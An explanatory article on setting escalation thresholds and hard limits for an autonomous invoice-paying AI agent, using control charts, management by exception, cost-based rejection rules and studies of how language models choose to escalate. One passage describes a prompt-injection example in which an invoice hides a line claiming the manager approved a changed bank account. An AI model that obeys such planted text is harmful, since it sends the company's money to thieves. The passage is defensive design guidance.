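# Designing escalation thresholds for autonomous AI agents with statistical process control

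## What an escalation rule has to decide

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, where a chatbot would only draft the message or suggest the payment. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes agent systems as perceiving their environment, making decisions and acting towards specific goals "without constant human intervention". People still intervene some of the time, and someone has to decide in advance when they should.

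An escalation is a decision that the agent hands back to a person instead of acting on it. An escalation rule sets when the agent does this. Offices have long used the same principle, called management by exception, in which clerks settle routine matters and pass unusual ones up. An agent may make a thousand decisions a day with nobody watching, so its designer has to write down how to recognize the unusual cases that an experienced clerk would notice without a rule.

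An escalation rule can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm calls in a person when nothing is wrong. A miss lets a wrong action through or leaves a decline in the agent's performance unnoticed. Suppose an agent estimates the chance of error for each decision and escalates any decision whose estimate is above a set level, the case threshold. With the threshold at 5%, take 100 decisions whose estimates fall between 3% and 5% and average 4%. The agent executes them all and, if the estimates are sound, about four turn out wrong. If the threshold is lowered to 3%, a person reviews all 100 and can catch those four, but also reviews about 96 decisions that were fine. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Only better estimates can reduce both, because they give wrong decisions higher estimates than correct ones more often.

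### The invoice agent

In this example, which uses invented round figures, an agent in a company's accounts department reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and executes 1,000 payments a day without human approval, not counting the invoices it escalates. Each human review costs $6, and each wrong payment costs the company $120. Every day an auditor checks 50 executed payments chosen at random, regardless of the agent's confidence. This audit sample provides the company's only unbiased estimate of how often executed payments are wrong. The error rate is usually 2%, but it rises to 5% in a degraded state, such as after a bad software update.

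| State of the agent | Error rate | Wrong payments a day | Loss a day | Average number of wrong payments in the audit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 2% | 20 | $2,400 | 1 |
| Degraded | 5% | 50 | $6,000 | 2.5 |

Sending every payment to a reviewer would cost $6,000 a day and save at most $2,400 in the usual state, so the company has to be selective. It also has to act quickly, because every day in the degraded state costs an extra $3,600. But the auditor's only evidence of that state is an average of one and a half more wrong payments than before.

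### Two questions

The rule for this agent has to determine whether each payment decision is safe before the money leaves. It also has to determine whether the agent's behaviour has changed, which must be judged over a long run of payments because no single payment can settle it. A process alarm is a signal that the behaviour has probably changed.

A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the other. Suppose the agent has run at 2% for six months, and this morning an invoice arrives from a familiar supplier for forty times the usual amount, with a new bank account. The agent has not changed, but a person should review the invoice, because the agent's good record comes from invoices unlike this one and is nearly useless here.

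A case threshold can miss a slow decline in the agent's accuracy. The threshold is 5%, and the estimated chance of error on an ordinary invoice is about 2%. Over two months, suppliers switch to a new layout that the agent reads less well, and the true chance of error rises to 4%. Even if the agent's estimates track this rise exactly, every ordinary invoice stays under the threshold, so the agent escalates none of them, and wrong payments double from 20 a day to 40. If the estimates stay at 2%, the true error rate can pass 5% without any extra escalations. A person who judged the risk of each payment separately would also keep finding it acceptable.

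### Shewhart's control chart

Factories faced the second question long before software did. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum of 16 May 1924, according to NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, part of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reprints the memorandum, which proposed an inspection report that would show whether changes in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant. The share of wrong payments in the invoice audit is the same kind of number.

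Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) starts with the example of a person writing the letter *a* again and again, trying to make every one alike. The letters still differ because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and there are countless other causes. Yet they stay within a certain range, and a reader can tell them from someone else's. Shewhart calls a phenomenon controlled when past experience allows people to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. He attributes this variation to a constant system of chance causes. Assignable causes are those outside the system, which people can find and remove. Later writers mostly call the two types common causes and special causes. For the invoice agent, faint scans and ambiguous order numbers are common causes, which lead to about 20 wrong payments every day. The bad software update is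 a special cause.

A control chart separates the two by plotting a statistic over time around a centre line, which marks its average while the process is stable. The control limits lie on either side of this line, usually three standard deviations away (the standard deviation, or sigma, measures the ordinary spread of the plotted values). When the statistic is the fraction of faulty items, with average p and n items in each sample, the limits are p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n). Somebody looks for a special cause only when a point falls outside the limits.

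Shewhart's own data show why judging by eye alone is unreliable. He tabulated a year of monthly inspections for two kinds of telephone apparatus, with average defect rates of 1.1% and 0.95%. Both had a worst month of about 3%. For the first kind, with about 480 items inspected a month, the formula puts the upper limit near 2.5%, and two months exceeded it. For the second, with about 150 items a month, the limit is near 3.3%, and no month reached it. A 3% month was therefore a signal only for the first kind, because defect rates vary more by chance in small samples.

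Shewhart said plainly that probability theory does not single out three as the right multiple. Limits that are too tight waste money on searches for trouble that does not exist, and limits that are too loose miss trouble that does. He settled on three because experience suggested it was an acceptable economic value. His factory evidence covered about thirty telephone items. As engineers traced and removed the causes behind out-of-limit points, the share of items in control rose from 68% in 1923–24 to 84% by late 1926, and average defects fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. Shewhart called this evidence one-sided because it shows that points outside the limits have findable causes but leaves open whether points inside them do too. He had less evidence about points inside the limits, from tests of a new insulating material. Several averages fell outside the limits, and research found and removed several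 causes. The next series stayed inside, and considerable further work found no more causes. These results are decent support for a rule of thumb in manufacturing, but they do not establish that three sigma is right for an agent that pays invoices.

For a normally distributed measurement, three-sigma limits give a false alarm on 2.7 points in 1,000, half of them at the upper limit. In *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, Shewhart (1939) accepted about that rate and added that the choice depends largely on how much it costs to look for a problem that doesn't exist. Counts of rare errors have a lopsided distribution, which makes false alarms at the upper limit more likely. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* gives a rate of 9 in 1,000 at that limit for a count that averages 0.8.

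The invoice audit has this problem too. Its centre line is one wrong payment in 50 and its upper limit is 3.97, so four wrong payments raise a process alarm. When the agent is in its usual state, this happens by chance on 1.8% of days, or about once every eight weeks. In the degraded state it happens on 24% of days. Lowering the threshold to three wrong payments would detect the degraded state on 46% of days, but would also raise a false alarm on 7.8% of ordinary days, or about one in thirteen. The process alarm therefore involves the same trade-off as the case threshold. Later charts, such as the CUSUM, improve this trade-off by adding up evidence across days. Designers compare charts by average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm.

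### In control and good enough

The phrase "in control" misleads most newcomers. NIST's *What to do if "In Control" but Unacceptable?* uses it to mean only that a process is statistically predictable, so the process's average may still be far too high. Control limits are calculated from the process's past behavior, independently of what its owner will tolerate, which manufacturers call the specification.

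If the invoice agent had had a 5% error rate from its first day, and its designers had drawn the chart from those first weeks, the centre line would sit at 2.5 wrong payments and the upper limit at 7.1. The company would lose $6,000 a day with hardly any process alarms, because an agent that has always been bad stays within limits drawn from its own record.

The chemist Stanley Deming, in American Laboratory's *Statistics in the Laboratory* (2016), follows the statistician Donald Wheeler in treating "In statistical control?" and "Within specifications?" as independent questions. All four combinations of answers occur. Deming worries most about a process that meets its specification but is not stable, because managers see acceptable output and leave the process alone until it fails. An agent whose error rate averages 1.5% but has unexplained jumps would be in that position.

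The remedies also differ. The response to an alarm is to find out what changed and when. A steady error rate that is too high has no such event behind it, so searching a single batch for the cause is wasted effort. Lowering the rate takes a better model, cleaner input or a stricter case threshold. The rate has to be stable first, because nobody can tell whether a redesign helped while the rate is changing for other reasons.

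### Language models as a process to monitor

Xie (2026), a statistician at Georgia Tech, argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that trustworthy deployment of these models is a problem of statistical process control. Readers may reasonably doubt that methods used on telephone parts carry over to language models, but Xie argues that they do. Xie wants the question about a deployed system to shift from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?"

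Xie's argument begins with a deployed model handling a stream of requests in which earlier outputs shape later inputs, through users who adapt, tools that return results and documents that the system retrieves. Xie proposes scoring each completed interaction on a property that matters, such as reliability or agreement with later human corrections. A detection statistic summarises the scores so far, and an alarm follows the first time it exceeds a limit. The designer sets this limit to keep false alarms rare while the system behaves as it did in a reference period, and also aims for a short delay between a real change and the alarm. This method is classical, but Xie adds to the list of things that can drift. In an ordinary prediction system, the incoming data or their relation to the right answer can change. With a language model, the model itself may also change under an update, as may the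 retrieval system, the tools or the policy on refusals.

Xie's article is a position piece for a statistics journal and contains no experiment, so it supports the framing but doesn't show how well any particular chart performs on an agent. Xie also acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that the textbook calculations, including the 1.8% above, treat errors as independent draws at a constant rate. If one supplier's new template causes forty errors in a morning, wrong payments come in clumps, the daily count varies more than the formula allows, and false alarms become more frequent. Xie's answer is to keep monitoring but use methods built for dependent data. That seems right to me as far as it goes, though these methods require more of the designer than Shewhart's required of a factory inspector.

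Some practitioners have come to a similar view. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, describes a "statistical" kind of trust, in which correctness is a distribution and the system is monitored at run time for drift from an acceptable one. Its clearest advocate was one participant, who works in defence surveillance. The study rates this kind of trust the most demanding to put into practice, because the organisation around the system has to accept statistical success criteria. The accounts department, for example, would have to agree in advance that 20 wrong payments a day is normal.

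In Xie's account, the two questions are also connected, because the case threshold works only if the estimated chances of error are sound, and those estimates rest on past behaviour. Xie notes that when a detector signals a break, the old guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt under the new conditions. A process alarm on the invoice agent therefore casts doubt on every payment the case threshold still lets through, including those with an estimated risk of 2%.

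## Decisions that always go to a person

A case threshold relies on the agent's own estimate of its chance of error, and a process alarm usually comes only after wrong payments have gone out. Some decisions need a stricter rule, because a single mistake would do too much damage or because nobody has authorized the agent to make them. The designer's first step is to find these decisions and set a hard limit on each, which is a fixed rule that sends the decision to a person or forbids the action, however confident the agent is.

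### Management by exception

In *Shop Management*, the American engineer Frederick Taylor (1911) described the manager of a large business who is swamped by letters and reports and initials every one, believing that this keeps him in touch. Under Taylor's "exception principle", the manager instead receives only condensed reports with comparisons in them, after an assistant has marked the exceptions "to the past averages or to the standards". Reading these reports takes a few minutes, and Taylor says the manager should spend the time saved on broad policy and on judging the people in important posts.

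Taylor wanted the assistant to check against both past averages and standards, which differ much as control limits differ from specifications. He also wanted especially good results marked, which designers of alarms tend to forget. If the invoice agent's audit found no wrong payments in a week of 250 checks, the company should be suspicious. At a 2% error rate, that happens by chance in about one week in 160, so the auditor may have stopped looking properly.

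Taylor complained that firms used the principle here and there without seeing that it applied everywhere. Bittel's 1964 book *Management by exception*, subtitled "systematizing and simplifying the managerial job", was devoted to it. The system has four parts: a standard, a tolerance, a named person and a report. For the invoice agent, the standard might be that the price on the invoice matches the order. The tolerance is the difference that the agent may accept alone, say 2%. The named person might be the accounts manager, with a deputy for holidays. When an invoice exceeds the tolerance, that person gets a report of what the agent expected and what it found. Of the four parts, designers most often neglect the named person, and then the reports pile up in a shared inbox that nobody has a duty to read.

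In *Management by Exception*, Simpson (1971), a colonel who ran the US Army's M60 tank project, describes checking the supply of all 27 types of filter in the tanks with a chain of yes-or-no questions. Any "no" set a filter aside under that problem. One army command managed 25 of the filters. Four of these had no computer record, and another four had less stock than the safety level. Simpson's office investigated those eight and left the other 17 alone. Most of the problems were in the records. Three filters belonged to a different supply centre, one had a new stock number and one had a wrong stock count, while the other three turned out to have enough stock.

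In Simpson's chart, a missing record counted as a "no". Software can easily do the opposite, because a comparison with an empty field may not raise a flag. If the supplier file has no bank details for a payee, the agent can't check the invoice against them, and that alone is enough reason for a person to review it.

Management by exception was popular long before its literature properly defined an exception. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, pointed out that very little had been written on what an exception was, and that nobody can manage by exception without knowing. Lewis defined it as "a significant change with an identifiable cause". This is close to Shewhart's assignable cause and suits a process alarm well, but it does not suit a hard limit. A person should see the first payment to a new supplier because of what could go wrong, even if the company takes on new suppliers every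 day and the payment is therefore not a change.

### Watching for deviations or waiting for failures

Management researchers distinguish active management by exception, in which a leader watches for deviations and steps in before they do harm, from the passive form, in which the leader waits until something has gone wrong.

The active form seems to matter more in dangerous work. *Contextualizing leadership* (Guediri, Clarke and O'Connor, 2017) found that it was more strongly linked to workers' participation in safety activities, and to helpful work beyond their formal duties, when workers thought accidents were likely.

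The wider evidence is thin. *Impact of leadership styles on safety performance in risky workplaces* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 102 studies with 107,109 participants. Transactional leadership, the broader style that includes active management by exception, had a correlation of 0.19 with safe behaviour, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation between workers. For laissez-faire leaders, who mostly stay out of the way, the correlation was −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.36, which is too wide to show whether staying out of the way does harm. The analysis left out accident records and used only workers' self-reports.

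I would not rely on these numbers when designing software, but an argument about timing does carry over to agents. Waiting for failures is tolerable when somebody can still repair them. Suppose a thief writes to the company in a supplier's name and asks it to pay into a new bank account. Under the passive form, the company learns of the fraud when the real supplier complains about an unpaid invoice, perhaps a month later, and by then the money has probably gone. If the agent instead pays the right supplier twice, the company can find the duplicate at the end of the month and ask for a refund.

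### Sorting the agent's actions

The designer should start by listing everything the agent's tools allow it to do, which is usually more than anyone expects it to do. An agent that can open the supplier file to read an address may also be able to edit the bank details in it.

The company should then answer four questions about each action on the list. How much could one mistake cost at worst? The $120 average for a wrong payment reflects ordinary slips, so it is the wrong figure here. Can the company undo the action, and how quickly? Does it affect people outside the company, who never agreed to bear the risk? Has someone with the power to authorize the agent to take the action done so? If a clerk in the department may approve at most $10,000, an agent doing the same work should have no higher limit.

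If an agent lacks the authority to take an action, the decision goes to a person, even when the action is small and reversible. Other factors, such as size and reversibility, need to be considered together, because a large payment to a supplier of twenty years may be easier to recover than a small one to a stranger.

| Action | Worst loss from one mistake | Can the company undo it? | Others affected | Does the agent have authority? | Rule |
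|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | None before payment | Yes | Nobody | Yes | Agent acts |
| Pay a known supplier's usual account, up to $10,000 | $10,000 | Usually, by refund | Few | Yes | Case threshold decides |
| Pay more than $10,000 | Full amount | Usually, by refund | Few | No | Person decides |
| Pay a new payee | Full amount | Rarely, if the payee is a fraud | Few | No | Person decides |
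| Pay into a changed bank account | Full amount | Rarely, if a thief sent the change | The real supplier goes unpaid | No | Person decides |
| Edit a supplier's bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | Only before the next payment | The supplier | No | Blocked |

Commercial products already offer settings of this kind. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes letting users choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each action. A user might let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. Anthropic also gives the example of an expenses agent instructed to flag anything over a hundred dollars.

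An instruction is a weak way to enforce a hard limit, though, because it works only as long as the model follows it. Anthropic warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material the agent has to read, and says that no single defence is enough. For example, an invoice could include a line in tiny print saying that the accounts manager has already approved the new bank account. The payment software should therefore enforce the limit itself by comparing the account number on the payment with the one on file and refusing to pay if they differ. Text on an invoice cannot change the result of that comparison, but editing the number on file could, so the last row of the table marks that action as "blocked" for the agent.

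### Setting the limits for the invoice agent

Suppose that on an ordinary day the limits send a person 12 invoices from new payees, eight other invoices above $10,000 and another five with changed bank details. The 25 reviews cost $150, which is little compared with the $2,400 a day that the company already loses to ordinary mistakes.

Whether a limit is worth its cost depends on rare events. Five reviews of changed bank details a day come to 1,250 over a year of 250 working days and cost $7,500. If a diverted payment loses $4,000 on average, the limit pays for itself by stopping two such payments a year. This assumes the reviewer catches the fraud, which normally requires phoning the supplier on a number already on file, since a forged invoice may carry a forged phone number.

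Two frauds in 1,250 cases is a rate of roughly 0.15%. Before the company could drop the limit and rely on the agent's own estimate to pick out the dangerous cases, it would need good evidence that fraud was rarer than this among the cases the agent let through. To be 95% confident of that, it would have to see about 2,000 such payments without a fraud, which would take more than a year and a half at five per working day. Thieves may change their methods in the meantime. When mistakes are both rare and expensive, there is hardly any data for checking a confidence score, and I think this is the best reason to use a fixed rule.

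The $10,000 limit on single payments leaves some gaps. A supplier that usually bills $200 could bill $8,000 and stay under it, so the company should add a relative limit, such as five times the supplier's largest invoice in the past year. Someone could also split a $30,000 bill into four payments of $7,500, so each payee needs a weekly limit too. And a thousand payments of just under $10,000 could add up to almost $10 million in a day without breaching any limit on a single payment. A cap on the daily total, set somewhat above the total for the busiest normal day, limits the loss if everything else fails.

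### How often agents take risky actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the broadest figures on real use. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the traffic of business customers and other developers. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

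The word "appeared" is needed in all three cases because Claude did the grading and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. In the checks Anthropic could make, Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Claude also could not distinguish real actions from tests, and a person may have reviewed some actions later, outside the data Claude was given. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have taken on longer tasks since then.

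If the 0.8% is roughly right, a rule that sends every irreversible action to a person would stop a typical agent eight times in a thousand calls, which most organisations could manage. The invoice agent isn't typical, since nearly all its consequential actions are payments. Its designer has to distinguish between payments, for example by whether the money is going to a familiar account. A designer would most like to know how many of the irreversible actions had a safeguard, but the three shares don't show that. Discouragingly, human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

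### When the law requires a person

The law requires human involvement in some decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An agent that turns down loan applications could fall under it. Proposed amendments to the regulation were not yet law in late October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced only that member governments had agreed on a position, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations were still to come.

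The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them. For the most part, it does not require a person to make each decision. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Paying a company's invoices is unlikely to fall under either law, but a designer whose agent makes decisions about individuals should check both again before launch.

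Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its evidence also comes largely from programmers, who can test code before they release it, but nobody can test a payment before sending it. Still, the invoice agent example supports the conclusion, since reviewing everything costs more than it saves. The argument is only against reviewing every action, so it doesn't rule out a short list of hard limits.

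### The objection that fixed limits are crude

Fixed limits escalate many routine cases. The company pays the same landlord $10,400 in rent every month, and the accounts manager has to approve it each time. The limits also miss cases that nobody foresaw. If a known supplier bills a normal amount to its usual account for goods that never arrived, the invoice passes every limit in the table. A good estimate of the chance of error might do better on both kinds of case, because it can be based on the whole invoice.

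The company can fix much of the first problem with standing approvals. For example, the accounts manager can approve the rent once for a specific landlord, account and amount, until the lease ends. This also removes some of the repeated prompts that reviewers learn to click through. The company should be slower to drop a limit just because it has caught nothing so far. If the limit needs to stop only two frauds a year to pay for itself, a year without one is weak evidence that it isn't worth keeping.

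Limits can cover some novel cases if they list what the agent may do and the agent must escalate everything else. A request to pay in cryptocurrency, for example, then goes to a person even if nobody thought to forbid it. But this won't catch a new trick inside an ordinary-looking invoice.

Fixed limits are still worth keeping because they fail in different circumstances from confidence scores. The more normal a forged invoice looks, the lower the agent's estimate of its risk is likely to be. A faulty software update can corrupt both the agent's estimates and its decisions. Neither problem changes the result of comparing account numbers. Fixed limits work best alongside a case threshold, which can catch some of the unusual invoices that stay within every limit.

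## Setting the threshold for a single decision from its costs

When a payment passes every hard limit, the case threshold determines whether a person reviews it. The designer can calculate this threshold from the cost of a review and the cost of an error.

### The break-even chance of error

Take one invoice and call its chance of error e. If the agent pays it without review, the company loses $120 with probability e, so the expected loss is 120e dollars. If the agent escalates it, the company pays $6 for the review and, provided the reviewer is always right, loses nothing more. Escalating is cheaper when 120e is greater than 6, so when e is above 6/120, or 5%. In general:

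escalate when e > cost of a review ÷ cost of an error

If the agent pays an invoice with an 8% chance of error without review, it loses $9.60 on average, so a $6 review saves a net $3.60. At 2%, the expected loss is $2.40, so the review costs $3.60 more than it saves.

Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published the standard account in 1970. In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, Hellman and Raviv (1970) state that a machine rejects an observation when the probability that its best guess is right is below a threshold t. The relative costs of error and rejection determine t, which is 95% for the invoice agent.

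The agent doesn't need an exact probability for every invoice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. An invoice goes to a reviewer whether its chance of error is 12% or 40%, so the estimates have to be most accurate near the 5% threshold.

The table below applies several thresholds to a hypothetical ordinary day, leaving out the 25 invoices that the hard limits send to a person. Of the other 1,040 invoices, 600 have a chance of error below 2% (averaging about 1.4%), 300 between 2% and 3% (averaging 2.5%), 100 between 3% and 5% (averaging 4%), 20 between 5% and 8% (averaging 6.5%), and 20 above 8% (averaging 20%).

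| Case threshold | Reviews | Cost of reviews | Wrong payments executed | Cost of wrong payments | Total for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 440 | $2,640 | 8.5 | $1,020 | $3,660 |
| 3% | 140 | $840 | 16 | $1,920 | $2,760 |
| 5% | 40 | $240 | 20 | $2,400 | $2,640 |
| 8% | 20 | $120 | 21.3 | $2,556 | $2,676 |
| No reviews | 0 | $0 | 25.3 | $3,036 | $3,036 |

The 5% threshold is the cheapest, but it still lets through 20 wrong payments a day. That is only 2% of the payments executed, because most invoices have a chance of error far below the threshold. A manager who finds 20 too many can lower the threshold, but the extra reviews will cost more than the errors they prevent.

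### Losses that differ from case to case

The $120 is an average, and the rule works better with the likely loss on the specific invoice. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derive such a threshold for a bank. Investigating a transfer costs a fixed sum, and missing a fraud costs the amount transferred, so the threshold is the cost of investigating divided by the amount transferred. In their example, investigating costs €10, so the threshold for a €1,000 transfer is 1%. If the transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, the bank should investigate even though it is probably legitimate, because letting it through would cost €100 on average.

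For the invoice agent, counting the full amount of a wrong payment would overstate the loss, since the company gets most wrong payments back. Suppose instead that a wrong payment costs $20 in staff time plus 2% of the amount. An error on a $500 invoice then costs $30, and the threshold is 20%. At $5,000 the loss is $120 and the threshold is again 5%, while at $10,000 the threshold falls to 2.7%. A flat 5% threshold would waste reviews on small invoices and let some large ones through that should be reviewed.

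Höppner and colleagues also trained two fraud models to minimize money lost and tested them on 31,763 transfers from a large bank. The models saved an average of €0.62 and €3.25 more per transfer than their standard versions. Every model in the comparison used the varying threshold, so the test supports training on costs but doesn't measure the benefit of the varying threshold. One of the new models saved the most money but had the worst F1 score, a common measure of accuracy on rare cases, so a bank choosing by F1 would have picked a model that saved less.

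The loss from an error can also depend on what the system proposes to do. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. It assumes that missing a warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm three and an expert review one. An expert should therefore check a prediction of a safe day when its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a prediction of a warm day when that chance is above 33%. The invoice agent can also make two kinds of error, approving a bad invoice or rejecting a valid one. If rejecting a valid invoice costs the company only $15 in late fees and apologies, the agent should reject without asking unless its chance of being wrong is above 40%.

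### When the reviewer can be wrong

So far the reviewer has been perfect. Suppose instead that the reviewer decides the case afresh and is right with probability q. Escalating then costs the $6 fee plus (1 − q) × $120 for the reviewer's own mistakes. If the agent is right with probability b, acting costs (1 − b) × $120. Setting the two against each other gives:

escalate when b < q − cost of a review ÷ cost of an error

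*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this form for a small language model that can hand its work to a stronger one, and the arithmetic is the same when the reviewer is a person. If the reviewer is right 97% of the time (q = 0.97), escalating costs $6 + $3.60 = $9.60. The agent should then escalate when its chance of being right is below 92%, so the case threshold rises from 5% to 8%. The 20 invoices between 5% and 8% are no longer worth reviewing. If the reviewer is right only 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 15%.

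A bad reviewer can add errors as well as waste the fee. Yu and colleagues show that sending a set of cases to review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. In their river data, the formula put the break-even accuracy at 93%, and the measured value was between 90% and 95%. The invoice agent gets 98% of its ordinary payments right. If a reviewer with 97% accuracy decided all 1,000 afresh, the company would pay $6,000 for the reviews and end up with 30 wrong payments instead of 20.

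The formula uses one q for every case, but reviewers probably do worse on the difficult invoices that an agent escalates. The company should therefore measure q on escalated invoices, not on a general sample. Many reviewers also see the agent's proposal and approve or stop it instead of deciding afresh. For them, the company needs a version of the rule based on the catch rate.

### What a biased estimate costs

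DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in the agent's estimates raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias in the same direction raises it further. Such a bias has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the designer sets the threshold at 5% but the agent understates every chance of error by three percentage points, the agent escalates only when the true chance is above 8%.

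The table above therefore also shows how much a biased risk estimate costs. Understating the risk by three points costs the company $36 a day compared with the best threshold. Overstating it by three points lowers the effective threshold to 2% and costs $1,020 a day. Overstating costs more because hundreds of invoices lie just below the threshold and only a few lie just above it. Even an agent so overconfident that it never escalates costs the company $396 a day, less than one that overstates the risk by three points. The order could be reversed with a different mix of invoices, so the designer should check how many cases lie near the threshold on each side.

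Biases are rarely the same for every kind of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. If the invoice agent is overconfident only on scanned invoices, a lower threshold for scans would compensate. Correcting the estimates is usually simpler, because one correction works for every threshold.

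A more elaborate estimate of risk may not lower costs. Yu and colleagues trained a model on six groups of warning signs to predict the river model's errors. It ranked risky days slightly better than the river model's own confidence did, scoring 0.889 against 0.869 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it cost 0.567 units a day and sent 44% of days to review, while Chow's rule applied to plain confidence cost 0.416 and sent 31%. One of the trained model's thresholds was 1%, and the hundred or so errors it learned from aren't many for telling a 1% risk from a 2% one. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 12 other prediction models, each method did better on six. A designer with few recorded errors should probably start with the simpler estimate.

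### Where language models put the threshold

A designer could leave the comparison to the language model by telling it to ask when unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models decide when to ask, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families.

They used records of real human decisions, each with two possible outcomes. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. A fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a side check. With each case the model received a signal, a sentence from a simple statistical model about how accurate a prediction would be. For example, one signal was that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The model made its prediction, saw it again,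 and chose to act on it or escalate.

All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their overall escalation rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate and called the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% the model's implicit threshold. This threshold is a probability of being right, so a higher one means more escalation, although one sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this relationship. GPT-5-mini had the lowest threshold, at 53%, so it tended to act even when its stated accuracy was only slightly above 50%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had thresholds above 100%, an artefact of fitting a straight line that was still above 50% escalation at perfect accuracy.

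A model's size did not predict its threshold. Qwen3.5-9B had a threshold of 56% and a much larger Qwen model had one of 81%, while GPT-5-nano, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, had one of 91%. None of these thresholds was wrong in itself, because nobody had told the models what an error or an escalation would cost. But a company that swapped one model for another could see its escalations multiply or nearly stop, even with the same instructions. For the invoice agent, whose correct threshold is 95% with a perfect reviewer, GPT-5-mini's threshold would be expensive.

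DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer its implied accuracy, meaning the accuracy that would justify escalating that often. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition pairs (66%). Averages hid much of the error. For example, GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. This method is indirect, since it assumes that a model uses its own estimate of its accuracy in the same way as a percentage given in the prompt.

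Two of the models were then told that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, so the correct threshold for answering is a 75% chance of being right. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the lower-cost choice.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Signal and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
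| Signal, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither the costs nor the reasoning had much effect alone. Even in the best result in the table, about one choice in eight is wrong, although a spreadsheet would make the same comparison correctly every time.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, did better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that read the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and checked whether the result was above 1. In the main test the trained model chose correctly 100% of the time, even on the film task, which the training had left out. Without the signal, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used made-up accuracy figures, mostly between 75% and 85%. The 84% score overstates how well the model did without the signal, because at a cost ratio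 of 50 a model can badly misjudge its accuracy and still choose correctly. At a ratio of 4, the score without the signal was only 48–68%.

The researchers note that their tasks had only two outcomes and that they assumed known, fixed costs. Newer models have also since overtaken all eight in the study. Still, the fine-tuning result shows that comparing a probability with a threshold is a separate job from producing a trustworthy probability. The comparison takes one line of ordinary software, so there is little reason to train a language model to do it. Producing a trustworthy probability is harder, and the training did not achieve it.

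Other tests of stated costs are less encouraging. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 frontier models hardly ever abstained on questions in mathematics, medicine and science when told the penalty for a wrong answer, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested small open models with three to eight billion parameters. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share of questions they declined by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised that share from 20% to 91%. So a model may escalate often because of how the prompt is worded, without responding to the stated costs.

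Unlike GPT-5-mini, Moon's models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the chance that their answer was right. Most likely, a model needs both a supplied probability and enough reasoning to use it, but no single experiment here tests this directly. Models do use some internal estimate of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B, given no threshold, tended to abstain once its confidence fell below about 39%, far below the 95% that the invoice agent needs.

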